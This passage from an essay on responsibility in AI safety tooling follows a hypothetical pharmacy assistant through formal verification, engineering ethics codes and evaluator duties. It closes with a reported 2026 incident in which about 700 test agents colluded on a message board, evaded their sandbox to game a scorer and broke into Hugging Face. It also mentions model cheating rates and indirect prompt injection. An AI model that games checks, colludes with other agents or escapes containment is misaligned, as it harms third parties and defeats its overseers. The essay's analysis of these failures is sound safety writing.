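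Brendan Long objected in a comment on Hoang's post that a system that needs such exact instructions is dangerous anyway. Hoang tried 41 versions of the prompt and could see which ones worked, but someone using an AI agent at work needs the first version to work. That is a good reason for buyers to prefer a broad definition of cheating. A researcher studying whether models deceive people deliberately would need a narrower one, so the two could publish very different cheating rates for the same games.

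Gray Swan's scores span such a wide range that a modest change of definition probably wouldn't put Gemini 3.8 Flash ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra, but it could easily reorder models with similar scores. The error range for Claude Opus 5.5 alone runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, without counting any disputes over doubtful cases. Outsiders would find it hard to dispute those cases because Gray Swan keeps its test items private.

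Rankings also depend on which failure is measured. Another of the tracker's 17 tests measures resistance to "indirect prompt injection", in which an attacker hides instructions in material an agent will read. According to Faisal, Google's newest models were among the best at this but did worse than OpenAI's and Anthropic's best models on cheating. A pharmacy whose assistant reads web pages written by strangers might reasonably care more about hidden instructions, while a software company might care more about cheating.

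### The parts of a safety proof

Formal verification still leaves room for judgement about assumptions. A proof is either valid or not, but a valid proof shows only that its conclusion follows from its assumptions. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, divides the task of proving an AI system safe into a world model, a specification and a verifier. The world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and the specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier supplies a proof, which other people can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

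For the pharmacy's assistant, the three parts might look like this.

| Part | Possible content | Value choices |
|---|---|---|
| World model | The ingredients of every remedy, and assumptions about what customers take | Which customers and which mistakes to allow for |
| Specification | No answer may bring a customer's total paracetamol above 4 grams in 24 hours | Which harms to rule out, and how much risk to accept |
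| Verifier | A program that looks for a proof and checks it | What to do when it finds no proof |

The specification involves value judgements. Four grams of paracetamol a day is the usual maximum for a healthy adult, but some people with liver disease should take less. A lower limit for everybody would protect them but leave many other customers in more pain than necessary. If a specification allows a small probability of harm instead of forbidding it completely, somebody also has to choose that probability.

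No world model includes everything, so even one meant to be purely factual depends on the modellers' choices about what to include. If this one covers only the remedies that a customer mentions, the proof won't account for tablets she took that morning and forgot about. The modellers could instead assume that every customer has already taken some paracetamol, which would be safer but would make the assistant refuse many reasonable requests. They also face Rudner's problem of deciding when they have enough evidence that the model is accurate.

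The verifier has the best claim to neutrality, because whether a proof is valid doesn't depend on anyone's values. But finding a proof may take too long, and then someone must decide whether the system should send the answer anyway. This may happen less often in future, since AI systems have become much better at finding proofs. However, that skill doesn't help anyone choose a dose limit or find out what customers actually take.

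### Whether writing the rules down shows who is responsible

It may be enough that people can see these choices. In *Code is Ethics*, Rolf Drechsler and Lüth argue that developers, never the program itself, make the ethical decisions, often without noticing, and that these decisions are then hard to see in the code. A formal specification is shorter and clearer than code, so the developers' decisions should be easier to find there.

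Their first example is a bank's program for setting credit limits. Let credit(*n*, *p*) be the most that the bank will lend to a person with the name *n* and the postcode *p*. The bank can rule out discrimination by postcode with one line:

credit(*n*, *p*) = credit(*n*, *q*) for all postcodes *p* and *q*

In words, changing the postcode must never change the limit. The bank can publish this rule and prove that its program obeys it while keeping the program secret. That would make trade secrecy a weaker excuse than it was for the software that scored defendants' risk of reoffending.

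However, what a written specification omits is harder to notice than what it includes. The rule does not restrict how the program treats names, so a program could satisfy it and still lend less to people whose surnames are common in a particular minority. Anyone who read the rule would see that the bank had thought about postcodes, but might not notice that it had forgotten names or left them out on purpose.

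Drechsler and Lüth's other example is a self-driving car. The designers want to guarantee that the car never moves into a space where its sensors have just detected an obstacle. This prevents collisions only if the obstacles stand still. If they can move at any speed in any direction, no car can be safe, so the designers must assume a maximum speed. They also need assumptions about what people look like to a sensor. Drechsler and Lüth mention that the safety literature assumes a worker's leg is at least 8 centimetres thick. That is sensible in a factory, but a toddler's leg can be thinner, so the same assumption on a residential street could leave out some of the people most at risk. This supports Drechsler and Lüth's view, because critics can object to a stated number more easily than to one that a programmer might otherwise have buried in thousands of lines of code.

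Critics of formal verification for AI make the more basic objection that proofs are about symbols, while people want safety in the world, which nobody can specify completely. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used formal verification to check the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. The checks could rule out certain faults in the program, but not a short circuit or a defective transistor. By one estimate, software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk that a Mars mission will fail.

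Harm to people is even harder to express in symbols. A genuine photograph can mislead people if someone publishes it with the wrong caption, so a rule against false images wouldn't stop all misinformation. Predicting exactly what a new virus would do to a human body might require simulating the body. In 2022, researchers could simulate one unusually simple cell for 20 minutes, and a human body has around 36 trillion cells.

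Supporters reply that the critics are demanding the wrong kind of proof. Making a DNA-printing machine safer, they argue, doesn't require simulating a human body. A board of biosafety experts could list the permitted sequences, and engineers would only have to prove that the machine can't print anything else. Engineers in every field work with simplified models, and chip designers get reliable products from them. Other proposed guarantees are similarly narrow, such as a guarantee that nobody can log in to a computer without the right credentials.

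The reply works for the printing machine only because the board does the difficult part, which is deciding how much evidence to require before permitting a sequence. If it requires too little, somebody may print a dangerous virus, and if it requires too much, a vaccine researcher may wait months for permission to print something harmless. The proof can't settle how much evidence is enough, but it does make it easier to work out who was at fault if something goes wrong. Printing an unlisted sequence would suggest a mistake by the engineers, while a dangerous sequence on the list would suggest a mistake by the board. A manufacturer could honestly advertise that the machine prints only permitted sequences, but not that it is "provably safe", because nobody has proved that every permitted sequence is safe.

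The pharmacy chain could use the same method. Its pharmacists would approve a list of doses and combinations of remedies, and a small program between the model and the customer would block any recommendation that wasn't on the list. This would probably have prevented the injury, because the customer had mentioned the cold remedy, but it wouldn't protect someone who forgot to mention one. The chain would also know which pharmacist had approved each entry, so responsibility for a bad entry would be much easier to trace than responsibility for the model's answer.

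### What customers can decide for themselves

A toolmaker might accept all this and say that it supplies the mathematics, while its customers make the value judgements when they choose the threshold or write the specification. This arrangement has considerable advantages. A pharmacy chain knows its customers better than a filter firm does, and can ask its own pharmacists how bad a wrong dose would be. Letting each business decide would also stop one supplier from imposing the same trade-off on thousands of them.

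But customers often keep a product's default settings. If the filter arrives on setting B, a busy chain may never find out that setting A exists. The firm would then have decided, for every chain like this one, that 80 more dangerous answers a month are acceptable in exchange for 44,955 fewer wrong blocks. The firm could instead make each customer choose a setting before the filter will run. That helps only if the customer sees both kinds of mistake side by side, preferably with numbers from its own traffic. A small pharmacy may have no such numbers and may reasonably ask the firm what it recommends, which leaves the judgement with the firm again.

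Even a customer who studies the threshold carefully can choose only where to cut a ranking that the firm has made. Suppose the filter scores the wrong paracetamol dose 30 out of 100 for danger and a harmless question about sleeping pills 60, because the people who labelled its training examples worried more about suicide than about accidental overdoses. No threshold will block the wrong dose and let the harmless question through. The chain can make the filter stricter or more lenient about everything, but it can't change which dangers the filter treats more strictly. To do that, it would need separate thresholds for different subjects, or the ability to label examples itself.

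Customers who write their own specifications have more control, but only over what the specification language can express. In Drechsler and Lüth's model of the car, the sensors report obstacles as a set of points, which doesn't distinguish five people from one. A customer who wanted the car to hit as few people as possible in an unavoidable crash couldn't write that rule unless the designers first grouped the points into separate objects. Drechsler and Lüth say that telling the car to hit as few of these objects as possible would be an ethical decision, visible in the specification. Leaving people out of the language is also a decision with ethical consequences, but it is much less visible because the specification has no line for anyone to question.

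The pharmacy chain could run into the same problem if its filter's rules can refer only to one answer at a time. It could then limit the dose in each answer but not the total over a conversation, and it might not realise that it needed a rule about totals until it tried to write one.

Rules in ordinary language avoid much of this difficulty. With a filter like OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, the chain could write that the assistant must not recommend a dangerous amount of paracetamol in total. But the model then has to interpret "dangerous", and it will do so as its training has taught it to. Even if the chain wrote "more than 4 grams in 24 hours" instead, the filter would still need to recognise every brand of cold remedy that contains paracetamol. A formal language would fix the rule's meaning exactly, but it limits what customers can ask for. If they use ordinary language to ask for almost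 anything, they leave more of the meaning to the company that trained the filter.

So customers can take over some of a toolmaker's value judgements, and they should answer for the ones they take over knowingly. If the chain compared the two settings and chose B because it wanted fewer complaints, it could hardly blame the filter firm for the extra missed answers. The firm would have a much weaker defence if it had installed B without asking and advertised only that the filter blocks very few safe answers. Either way, the chain would have had no say in how the firm labelled doubtful doses, unless the firm had shown it the labels.

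## What professional codes ask of engineers

When the filter firm chooses a default setting, its engineers usually have some part in the choice. Professional societies have published codes for how engineers should behave, and four are especially relevant. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM, 2018) wrote its code for everyone who works in computing, including students. The *Code of Ethics* that the IEEE Computer Society and the ACM produced together in 1999 is for software engineers. IEEE, a worldwide society for engineering and technology, has a much shorter code for its members. The US National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) wrote its code mainly for licensed engineers.

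None of the four codes mentions AI safety tools, but they do cover the people who make them. The software engineering code applies to anyone who helps specify, test or certify software, and according to its preamble, these people can "enable others to do good or cause harm".

### Putting the public first

All four codes rank the public above the client. IEEE and NSPE members must "hold paramount the safety, health, and welfare of the public". Under the software engineering code, engineers should serve their client and employer only in ways consistent with the public interest, and under the ACM code the public good is always the primary consideration. So the filter firm's engineers couldn't justify a lenient setting just because customers complain less about it.

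The public interest is not enough to determine how strict a safeguard should be, because missed dangers and needless blocks both harm the public. The ACM wants engineers to protect systems against misuse and to discourage security precautions that get in the way of legitimate use. While drafting the ACM's code of ethics, its task force turned down requests to define "harm" and "public good". It explained in Communications of the ACM that social values change and that professionals should be able to think such terms through for themselves.

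The software engineering code gives more guidance on how to make the choice. Under the code, engineers should make sure that significant trade-offs are clear to the client, that the client accepts them, and that users and the public can consider them. A firm that installed setting B without telling the pharmacy chain would break this rule, even if B were the better setting.

Under the same code, engineers shouldn't approve software without a "well-founded belief" in its safety, even if it does what its specification requires. If the filter passed every test on single doses but an engineer knew that customers often take several remedies at once, the engineer would have no good reason to think it safe for a pharmacy. The code also asks engineers to try to fully understand the specifications of software they work on. That applies more clearly to someone who writes a dose limit for the pharmacy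 than to the researchers behind a general proof tool, who may never see the specifications that other people check with it.

The ACM asks for "extraordinary care" in finding and reducing the risks of machine learning. If nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, its makers should reassess them often or not deploy it. This rule is demanding because it seems to cover almost every product built on a language model. The filter firm would have to retest its filter whenever the model changed, so it would need a way to learn of changes. The ACM also expects people who cause harm unintentionally to undo or reduce it as far as they can, even if they were only doing their assigned work. Everyone in the fire-suit case could say that they had done their job, but under this code they would still have had to reduce the harm where they could after the cleaner's death.

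Leaders have further duties once a system becomes part of society's infrastructure. They should monitor how widely people depend on it, because their responsibilities may grow with that dependence, and make sure that standards of care are developed where none exist. A filter used in one pharmacy chain probably wouldn't count as infrastructure. If most of a country's hospitals used it, the firm's leaders would have little excuse for not knowing who its customers were, because finding out would be part of their job.

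### Whether engineers can disclaim what customers do

None of the four codes allows engineers to disclaim responsibility for how people use their products. The software engineering code's preamble warns about enabling others to cause harm, so it is hard to read the requirement that engineers accept "full responsibility for their own work" as excluding what customers do with that work.

The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) code comes closest to a disclaimer. It requires members to accept personal responsibility but, except in cases of gross negligence, allows them to seek indemnification, a promise that someone else will cover the cost of claims against them. Indemnification changes who pays without changing who acted wrongly. The code also forbids engineers to use a company as a "cloak" for unethical acts.

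The ACM advises that when misuse or harm is predictable or unavoidable, the best option may be not to build the system. The word "may" allows for tools whose benefits outweigh their misuse. Still, Don Gotterbarn, who led the task force, told Xconomy in 2018 that programmers and company leaders should ask themselves, "Should I facilitate things that are bad for society?", and his own answer was no.

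In one of the ACM's fictional case studies, a medical researcher named Quinn has written a program that links anonymous genetic tests, anonymous diagnoses and public social media posts. After finding a bug, Quinn wants to publish the code so that others can look for more. Openness is normally good in research, and the program contains nobody's data, but strangers could use it to work out who the anonymous people are. The ACM therefore recommends that Quinn first consult the ethics board that approved the study, and consider sharing the code only on request and under restrictions. On this view, toolmakers have to think about what strangers might do with a tool, even if their own project is harmless.

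Another case concerns Rogue Services, a web host that promises to keep its customers online "no matter what". Most of these customers send spam or spread malicious software, and Rogue ignores every request to intervene. A security team responds with a worm that destroys the malicious services. The ACM thinks this can be justified if the team takes precautions to protect Rogue's innocent customers. It considers the duties of people who run ordinary hosts unsettled. GitHub, for example, stores code for programs that record people's keystrokes and for tools that test security by attacking it. So the ACM rejects neutrality as a blanket policy but does not ask toolmakers to give up all dual-use work.

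### Loyalty, secrecy and the duty to warn

Suppose an engineer at the filter firm discovers that the filter checks each medicine separately, so it misses dangerous combinations. She tells her manager, who plans to fix the fault in the next version and orders her not to tell customers before then. The codes differ somewhat on what she should do.

| Code | Keeping secrets | Reporting danger |
|---|---|---|
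| ACM | Protect confidential information unless it is evidence of a breach of the law, an organisation's rules or the code | Report signs of risk, and consider whistleblowing if leaders don't act |
| Software engineering | Keep secrets where this is consistent with the law and the public interest | Tell appropriate people or authorities about actual or potential danger |
| IEEE | No clause on clients' secrets | Promptly disclose anything that might endanger the public |
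| NSPE | One clause allows disclosures that the law or the code requires, while another forbids disclosure without consent | If overruled when life or property is in danger, notify the employer or client and any other appropriate authority |

The software engineering code most clearly permits an engineer to disclose a dangerous fault, because its secrecy rule has an exception for the public interest. The ACM's rule has no exception for danger as such, so she would have to argue that hiding the fault breaches the code. That argument seems right, since the code requires full disclosure of a system's limitations to the appropriate parties. NSPE's two secrecy clauses conflict, but NSPE puts public safety first, so it presumably favors disclosure.

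It is harder to say whom she should warn. The obvious next step is to tell the pharmacy chain, which might be enough. If the chain ignored her, she would need to report to an "appropriate authority", but none of the codes specifies one for a pharmacy's chat assistant. She should also make sure the fault is real before going outside the firm, because the ACM warns that careless reports can themselves cause harm.

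Engineers at Volkswagen faced a similar choice over software that reduced a car's pollution only when it detected an official test. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill recount the case in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (2018). The engineers objected to their managers but didn't go to the authorities. By one estimate, the extra pollution caused 59 early deaths in the United States alone. NSPE's rule would have required the engineers to go further if they thought lives were in danger, which is a lot to ask of someone who may lose their job. The software engineering code forbids managers to punish people for raising ethical concerns, and IEEE members promise not to retaliate against anyone who reports a violation. But a manager who ignores an ethics code may ignore these rules too.

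### Whether engineers have a duty to prove software correct

Professional codes require engineers to have a well-founded belief that software is safe, but they don't specify how much checking that takes. In *When Formal Systems Kill*, Abramson and Pike (2011) ask when engineers have a moral duty to use formal methods, the mathematical techniques behind formal verification. Pike worked for a company that does formal verification.

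Computers are unusual because they manipulate symbols according to exact rules and give exact, repeatable results. People can therefore describe a program in logic and prove how it will behave for every possible input, whereas testing covers only the inputs somebody tried. The proof holds only if the assumptions about the program's surroundings are correct.

Testing is also less reassuring for software than for most machines. An aircraft designer can allow for the unexpected by making a wing strong enough for one and a half times the expected load. Programmers can't add a safety margin like that, because changing a single digit can reverse what a program does. If proof can rule out a fatal error that testing might miss, there is a good case for using it where lives are at stake. Abramson and Pike don't claim their argument for a duty to use proof is airtight, and they think few specialists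 would call proof a moral imperative except in limited circumstances.

The main objection to formal methods is cost. Exact specifications are difficult to write, proofs can be complex, and programs are enormous. By one estimate, the Airbus A380 airliner has a billion lines of code, though much of it has nothing to do with safety. Car buyers may reasonably decide that anti-lock brakes aren't worth the extra money, and software buyers might decide the same about proofs. Companies that have adopted formal methods have mostly done so to save money. Intel hired more specialists after a flaw in its Pentium chip, found in 1994, cost it about half a billion dollars.

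Abramson and Pike express the problem as a dilemma. If formal methods are best practice, engineers who don't use them are negligent or incompetent. But if typical engineers lack the skill or time to use formal methods, those methods can't be best practice. The ACM code has the same difficulty because it tells professionals to follow "generally accepted best practices", so engineers could wait indefinitely for one another to start using formal methods.

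The dilemma has become easier to escape. AI systems are now much better at finding proofs, so lack of skill is a weaker excuse than it was in 2011. Engineers can also limit the duty to the parts where proof is practical, such as the small program that would check doses against the pharmacists' approved list. If a wrong dose could kill someone and the proof would take a few days, the firm should probably do it.

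Engineers who rely on proofs should also let other people inspect them. Pike once examined a published theory about a class of computer protocols. Its author had checked the proofs by machine, but three of the theory's four basic assumptions were wrong and contradicted one another. Other papers had cited the work two or three dozen times, and apparently nobody had noticed the errors. Pike could correct them only because the full specifications were public.

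### Whether codes change what people do

McNamara and colleagues tested the ACM code on 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers in the United States. Participants imagined they had just joined a company as lead developer. The researchers told about half of them that the company's culture was based on strong ethical standards. They told the others that it was based on the ACM code, and gave them a short version and a link to the full text. Everyone then considered 11 situations, many based on questions programmers had posted online, and chose between two actions or answered "unsure".

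The code made no statistically significant difference in any of the 11 situations, for students or professionals. In one, developers had to choose between copying work data to a personal hard drive and staying late at the office. About 84% of the professionals chose to stay late whether or not they had seen the code, so it could have improved few of their answers. It could have improved many more in the situation based on Volkswagen, where 21 of the 49 professionals who had seen the code were willing to write software that cheated the test, compared with 21 of the 56 who hadn't.

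This is discouraging, but the experiment had several limits. It measured what people said they would do, it gave them only two options when real decisions usually offer more, and a larger sample might have revealed a small effect. The comparison group had also heard about the company's strong ethical standards, so the experiment compared the code with a general appeal to ethics, which may have had its own effect. Having participants read the code once also can't show whether a code helps in other ways, such as by giving an engineer something to cite when refusing an order.

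Several earlier experiments in other fields found that people made fewer unethical decisions when they had a code, but others found no effect. A 1996 study of people who worked with information systems found that codes did little to prevent computer misuse, and that a tendency to deny responsibility mattered more. That is worrying for AI supply chains, where people can easily think that preventing harm is somebody else's job. No later experiment seems to have repeated the test of the ACM code with software developers.

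Real cases may influence engineers more than principles do. Nineteen of the students mentioned the Volkswagen scandal, and none of them agreed to write the cheating software. But they may already have been more interested in ethics, so hearing about the scandal may not have changed their minds. A filter firm could test this cheaply by teaching its new engineers about products like its own that had hurt people.

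### Why the codes have little force

Many developers don't know that the codes exist. Only 39 of the 105 professionals in the experiment knew that the ACM had one. The ACM can enforce its code only against its members and at its own events. It can expel a member, but most software engineers don't need membership or a licence to work. IEEE is much larger than most societies, with more than 460,000 members (Coughlin, 2025, *Ethics in AI and Humanity's Sustainability*), but over 171,000 of them are students. The software engineering code supposedly applies to anyone who claims to be a software engineer, but contains no penalties.

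The codes also address individuals, while firms make most of the important decisions. NSPE defends this by pointing out that real people provide professional services and set company policies, and the ACM has separate principles for leaders. But a sales director who has never belonged to an engineering society may choose a filter's default setting. When several firms contribute to a product, their engineers could all follow the codes and still leave nobody in charge of how the parts work together.

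Competition law limits what professional societies can require even of their own members. NSPE once banned competitive bidding, arguing that engineers who competed on price would cut corners on safety. The US Supreme Court rejected this argument in 1978, and NSPE had to delete the ban (NSPE, 2026). A society that wanted to stop its members from competing to sell the cheapest safety test might face the same objection.

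### What a signature adds

Licensed engineers in the United States have more to lose, because a state board can punish them for bad work. A licensed engineer signs and seals the plans for a bridge, for example. North Carolina's board can restrict an engineer's area of practice, require more education or order a new examination, according to training material from the state's transport department (NCDOT, 2026).

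The person who signs must be in "responsible charge" of the work. NSPE's *Responsible Charge* explains that this means taking an active part from conception to completion and either making the engineering decisions personally or supervising the people who make them. Reviewing finished documents isn't enough. By that standard, no one in the story is in responsible charge of the assistant, including the pharmacist who checks its answers.

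NSPE's ethics board applied the idea to AI in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*. In this hypothetical case, an environmental engineer used AI to draft a report on a groundwater contaminant and to design changes to equipment at the same site. The engineer checked the report carefully but only glanced at the designs before sealing them. The client found dimensions that didn't line up, and the designs omitted safety features that local rules required.

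The board didn't object to the engineer using AI, but found it unethical to seal the designs after such a brief review. It also criticised the engineer for putting the client's private information into the AI software without permission. The board compared the software to an intern, whose suggestions an engineer should question and understand before accepting. It didn't consider whether the software's makers had done anything wrong. A signature shows clearly who is responsible, but it can draw attention away from other contributors.

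The main codes have changed little since before the current wave of AI products. NSPE's history of its code lists no change after 2019, and the version of the IEEE code that Idaho State University reproduces dates from June 2020. The ACM task force declined to add principles on AI because it thought people could derive them from the general ones and that separate teaching material would be easier to update. Britain's Institution of Civil Engineers (ICE, 2026), however, overhauled its code in April 2026, partly because of AI.

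Licensing boards have mostly addressed engineers who use AI in their own work. In its 2025 AI guidelines, the North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors says that licensed engineers keep "complete responsibility" however much they use AI, and must keep records of their inputs and the AI's outputs. In January 2026 Idaho's board sent its engineers a national position statement, *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying*, but had not made it a legal rule. Engineers Europe's *Advice Note on AI* (2026) recommends that engineers who use AI apply their established principles, such as accountability and verification. This guidance makes it harder for engineers to blame the computer, but it does little to regulate the firms that make AI tools.

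The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE, 2023) argued that people who design, develop or oversee AI with a direct impact on public safety should meet the same standards as licensed engineers. It has since added people who deploy such AI. In comments to NIST, NSPE also asked that each AI project have a named person with the authority to approve or reject its methods. As a society of licensed engineers, NSPE has an obvious interest in extending licensing, but its proposal would help because often nobody in the AI supply chain has the job of rejecting unsafe methods.

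Under NSPE's existing rules, one engineer may sign for a whole project if qualified engineers have signed the parts they prepared. The same arrangement might work across several firms. In the pharmacy case, an engineer at the developer would sign for the model, one at the filter firm for the filter, and one at the chain for the complete assistant. The 2023 statement would hold upgrades to the same standard of care as the original launch, so a change to the model would need new checks.

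A bridge engineer can calculate what a beam will carry, but nobody can predict everything a language model will tell customers. North Carolina expects the person in charge to have full professional knowledge of the work and control over it. The chain's engineer would have neither for a model that another company trained and could change at any time, so a signature might only supply someone to blame. It would be fairer to ask each engineer to sign a narrower statement, such as one listing the questions the assistant may answer and the tests it passed. If the developer's engineer refused to sign for questions about doses, the chain would have a good reason to keep the assistant from answering them.

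## What evaluators owe to those who rely on their results

An engineer deciding whether to sign for the pharmacy's assistant would probably want test results from someone outside the firms involved. An evaluator tests an AI system, or reviews a developer's evidence that the system is safe, and reports what it found. The evaluator's client is usually the developer, but deployers and customers may also act on the report without having dealt with the evaluator.

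### How a test result changes what people do

Suppose a laboratory tested the pharmacy's filter before the chain bought it. The filter caught 98% of the dangerous answers to a sample of questions about single medicines, and the laboratory reported this figure and described the sample. The filter firm then advertised that its product "blocks 98% of dangerous answers". Reassured, the chain told its pharmacists to check one in ten answers about medicines instead of every one. It also put "safety-tested" on its website, so the customer with flu didn't think to check the packet.

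The laboratory did nothing wrong, and the firm left out only a few words. But the chain and the customer both became less careful because of a test that did not cover combined doses.

Even a result that everyone quotes correctly can lead to more injuries. At the stricter of its two settings, the filter missed 20 dangerous answers a month. If pharmacists check all 20 and catch 90%, two reach customers. If they check only one in ten, they catch about two and 18 reach customers, nine times as many, although the filter works as well as before. The chain may have good reasons to free its pharmacists for other work, but it needs to know how many mistakes they were catching, which the laboratory never measured.

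Whether it is reasonable to rely on a result depends on what each party knows.

| Who relies on the result | What they need to know |
|---|---|
| The filter firm | Which version and which kinds of question the laboratory tested, and how far off the figure could be |
| The pharmacy chain | Whether its customers ask similar questions, whether the filter has changed since the test, and which of its own checks the result can replace |
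| The customer | That the assistant can still get a dose wrong, and where to check |

The customer can't judge the quality of a test, so she has to trust whoever wrote the label. That gives the chain a stronger duty to word it carefully. "We tested this assistant on single medicines; ask a pharmacist before combining them" would have been more useful to her than "safety-tested".

People can be excused for reasonably relying on a result that turns out to be wrong. If the laboratory had invented its figure and the filter firm had no way of knowing, the laboratory would be to blame for the false figure. But the laboratory is responsible only for what it reported. If the chain read that the test covered only single medicines and still used the result to cut checks on combined doses, it would be responsible for that decision. The chain also keeps its duty to its customers whatever the laboratory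 found, because it can still limit the assistant or switch it off.

### How far off a result could be

Suppose the laboratory tried the filter on 300 dangerous answers and it caught all of them. This result wouldn't justify advertising a perfect score, because a filter that misses 1% of dangerous answers would still have about a 5% chance of catching all 300 (0.99 to the power of 300 is about 0.05). By the usual standard of 95% confidence, the laboratory could say only that the filter misses no more than about 1% of dangerous answers. If the assistant gives 1,000 dangerous answers a month, the filter could miss up to about ten of them. To lower the limit to 0.1%, the laboratory would need to test the filter on about 3,000 dangerous answers and find no misses.

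This calculation accounts only for chance in the selection of test questions. It assumes that those questions resemble the real ones and that the laboratory labelled them correctly. A laboratory that tested 3,000 questions about single medicines would have a precise figure but learn nothing about combinations. An evaluator should therefore publish the range in which the true figure probably lies and list the reasons that range could be wrong.

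### The PIP breast implants

The best-known dispute about what a certifier owes to strangers concerns Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French breast implant manufacturer. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-219/15* (2017), Elisabeth Schmitt received PIP implants in Germany in 2008. In 2010 the French authorities established that PIP had used industrial silicone that did not meet quality standards, and she had the implants removed. PIP had become insolvent, so she sought €40,000 from TÜV Rheinland, the German company that PIP had appointed to audit its quality system.

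TÜV Rheinland checked PIP's quality system, the procedures by which the manufacturer controlled its own production. It announced its visits in advance and did not examine the implants or PIP's business records. Schmitt argued that the delivery notes and invoices would have shown that PIP was using the wrong silicone.

The EU court ruled that certifiers had no general duty to make unannounced inspections or to examine devices or a manufacturer's records, according to Scottish Legal News' *Quality auditors of medical devices under no general obligation to ensure conformity*. But a certifier with evidence that a device might not meet the requirements had to take steps to make sure the manufacturer complied. The law firm Bristows' *Case Analysis* (2017) adds that the court saw protecting the end user as the purpose of the certifier's role, but left member states to decide whether patients could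 claim compensation.

National courts then reached different results. Germany's Federal Court of Justice dismissed Schmitt's claim in June 2017. In 2018, France's Court of Cassation overturned a judgment in TÜV Rheinland's favour and sent the case to the Paris Court of Appeal, which found in 2021 that the company had been negligent.

The EU ruling seems right that a certifier can owe something to patients even though the manufacturer pays it. But a certifier with no general duty to look at invoices will seldom find the evidence that would oblige it to act. A certifier that had to detect every fraud, however, would in effect be insuring the manufacturer, and would charge accordingly. Telling people what the certifier didn't check would reduce the problem. A surgeon who knew that nobody outside PIP had examined the silicone might have chosen another brand.

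AI evaluators have fewer legal duties than TÜV Rheinland and usually cannot keep a product off the market, but the duty to act on evidence applies well to them. If the laboratory heard that the filter was letting wrong doses through, it should check whether its result still held and warn the people relying on it.

### How METR stated the limits of its reviews

METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, has reviewed several reports in which Anthropic argues that its models pose low risks. In one, from February 2026, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development (R&D) was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support this claim. Finding a claim inadequately supported is different from finding the risk to be high, and readers need to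 know which the evaluator means.

Readers also need to know why an evaluator reached a conclusion. Suppose an evaluator agreed with a developer that the risk of a catastrophe was low, but only because the model wasn't capable enough to cause one. "The evaluator agrees that the risk is low" would be true but a poor guide to action, because the conclusion might no longer hold when the developer trained a more capable model. If the conclusion had rested on good safeguards, readers would have had more reason to expect the next model to be safe too. A pharmacy chain that cited a review of catastrophic risks as evidence about paracetamol doses would be making the same mistake as the filter firm in its advertisement.

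Outsiders cannot check evidence that a developer keeps secret, but an evaluator can tell them where they are relying on its word. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared drafts of its report with and without redactions, so METR could see what other readers would not. In March 2026, METR (2026) listed the public and non-public evidence for a review separately. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, opens with a statement about whether the companies had removed anything important to its conclusions. Any evaluator could copy these practices with little extra work.

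### Correcting results that others misuse

A careful report does little good if people quote only the reassuring part. The laboratory can't follow every mention of its work, but it can read its client's advertisements. Before starting a test, it could require the client to mention single medicines whenever it quotes the 98%, and reserve the right to publish a correction. If the filter firm refuses to change its advertisement, the laboratory should correct it publicly. It should also write to any buyers it knows relied on the claim.

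An evaluator that stayed silent would share some responsibility for the misunderstanding, because it would know that people were relying on its name and could easily set them right. But it would be unfair to blame it for being misquoted in a sales meeting it never heard about.

Results also go out of date. The laboratory should name the version it tested and say which changes would require a new test. When it corrects its own mistake, it should say what changed instead of quietly replacing the file. METR (2026) did something similar when it updated its review of Anthropic's R&D argument, publishing the original and updated versions together with an appendix on the differences. It also promised another update if Anthropic's later changes materially affected its opinions.

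### When the test itself does harm

So far the harm has come from people relying on a result, but in July 2026 a safety test harmed people who had nothing to do with it. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software, and had switched off some of the models' usual safeguards to see their full capabilities. The AI agents taking the test were supposed to work separately and without internet access.

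*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a later investigation by METR staff and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an improvised message board and that about 700 of them had joined an attack on Hugging Face. The agents seem to have been looking mainly for clues about how the test's automated scorer worked. Many had impossible tasks and aimed to make cheating look like a proper solution. They were trying to get past a check that OpenAI's version of the test didn't include.

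The agents got into parts of Hugging Face's working systems and obtained passwords, program code and a limited amount of private data. They also reached a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs and a user's account on another service, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

OpenAI's own accounts show that it had several warnings. The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the longer technical report OpenAI published with it.

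| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board and some forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A security alert led staff to the test, but they advised that it didn't need to stop |
| 5 July | Staff found that agents had taken control of an internal service, and took it offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumed the tests after making repairs |
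| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the break-in |
| 19–21 July | OpenAI noticed suspicious activity, connected it to Hugging Face, informed the company and then told the public |

OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have prompted it to respond sooner. The leaders who dealt with the problem on 5 July did not understand why the message board mattered, although another team had seen one in May. This is the problem of many hands inside a single company. Before June, OpenAI might have said that nobody expected agents to cooperate in this way. By 7 July it knew that agents in this test had already broken out of some of their restrictions, so it could have foreseen another escape, even if not the target.

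Researchers wrote ExploitGym, the collection of tasks, and OpenAI decided how to run it. Wijk and colleagues note that the researchers included impossible tasks by accident, because it can be hard to tell whether anyone could exploit a particular weakness. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from those 198. People who write such tests should warn users that some tasks may be impossible, and give agents a way to report such tasks and stop. OpenAI could also have used its earlier results to find the unsolved tasks, then removed them or limited the time agents spent on them.

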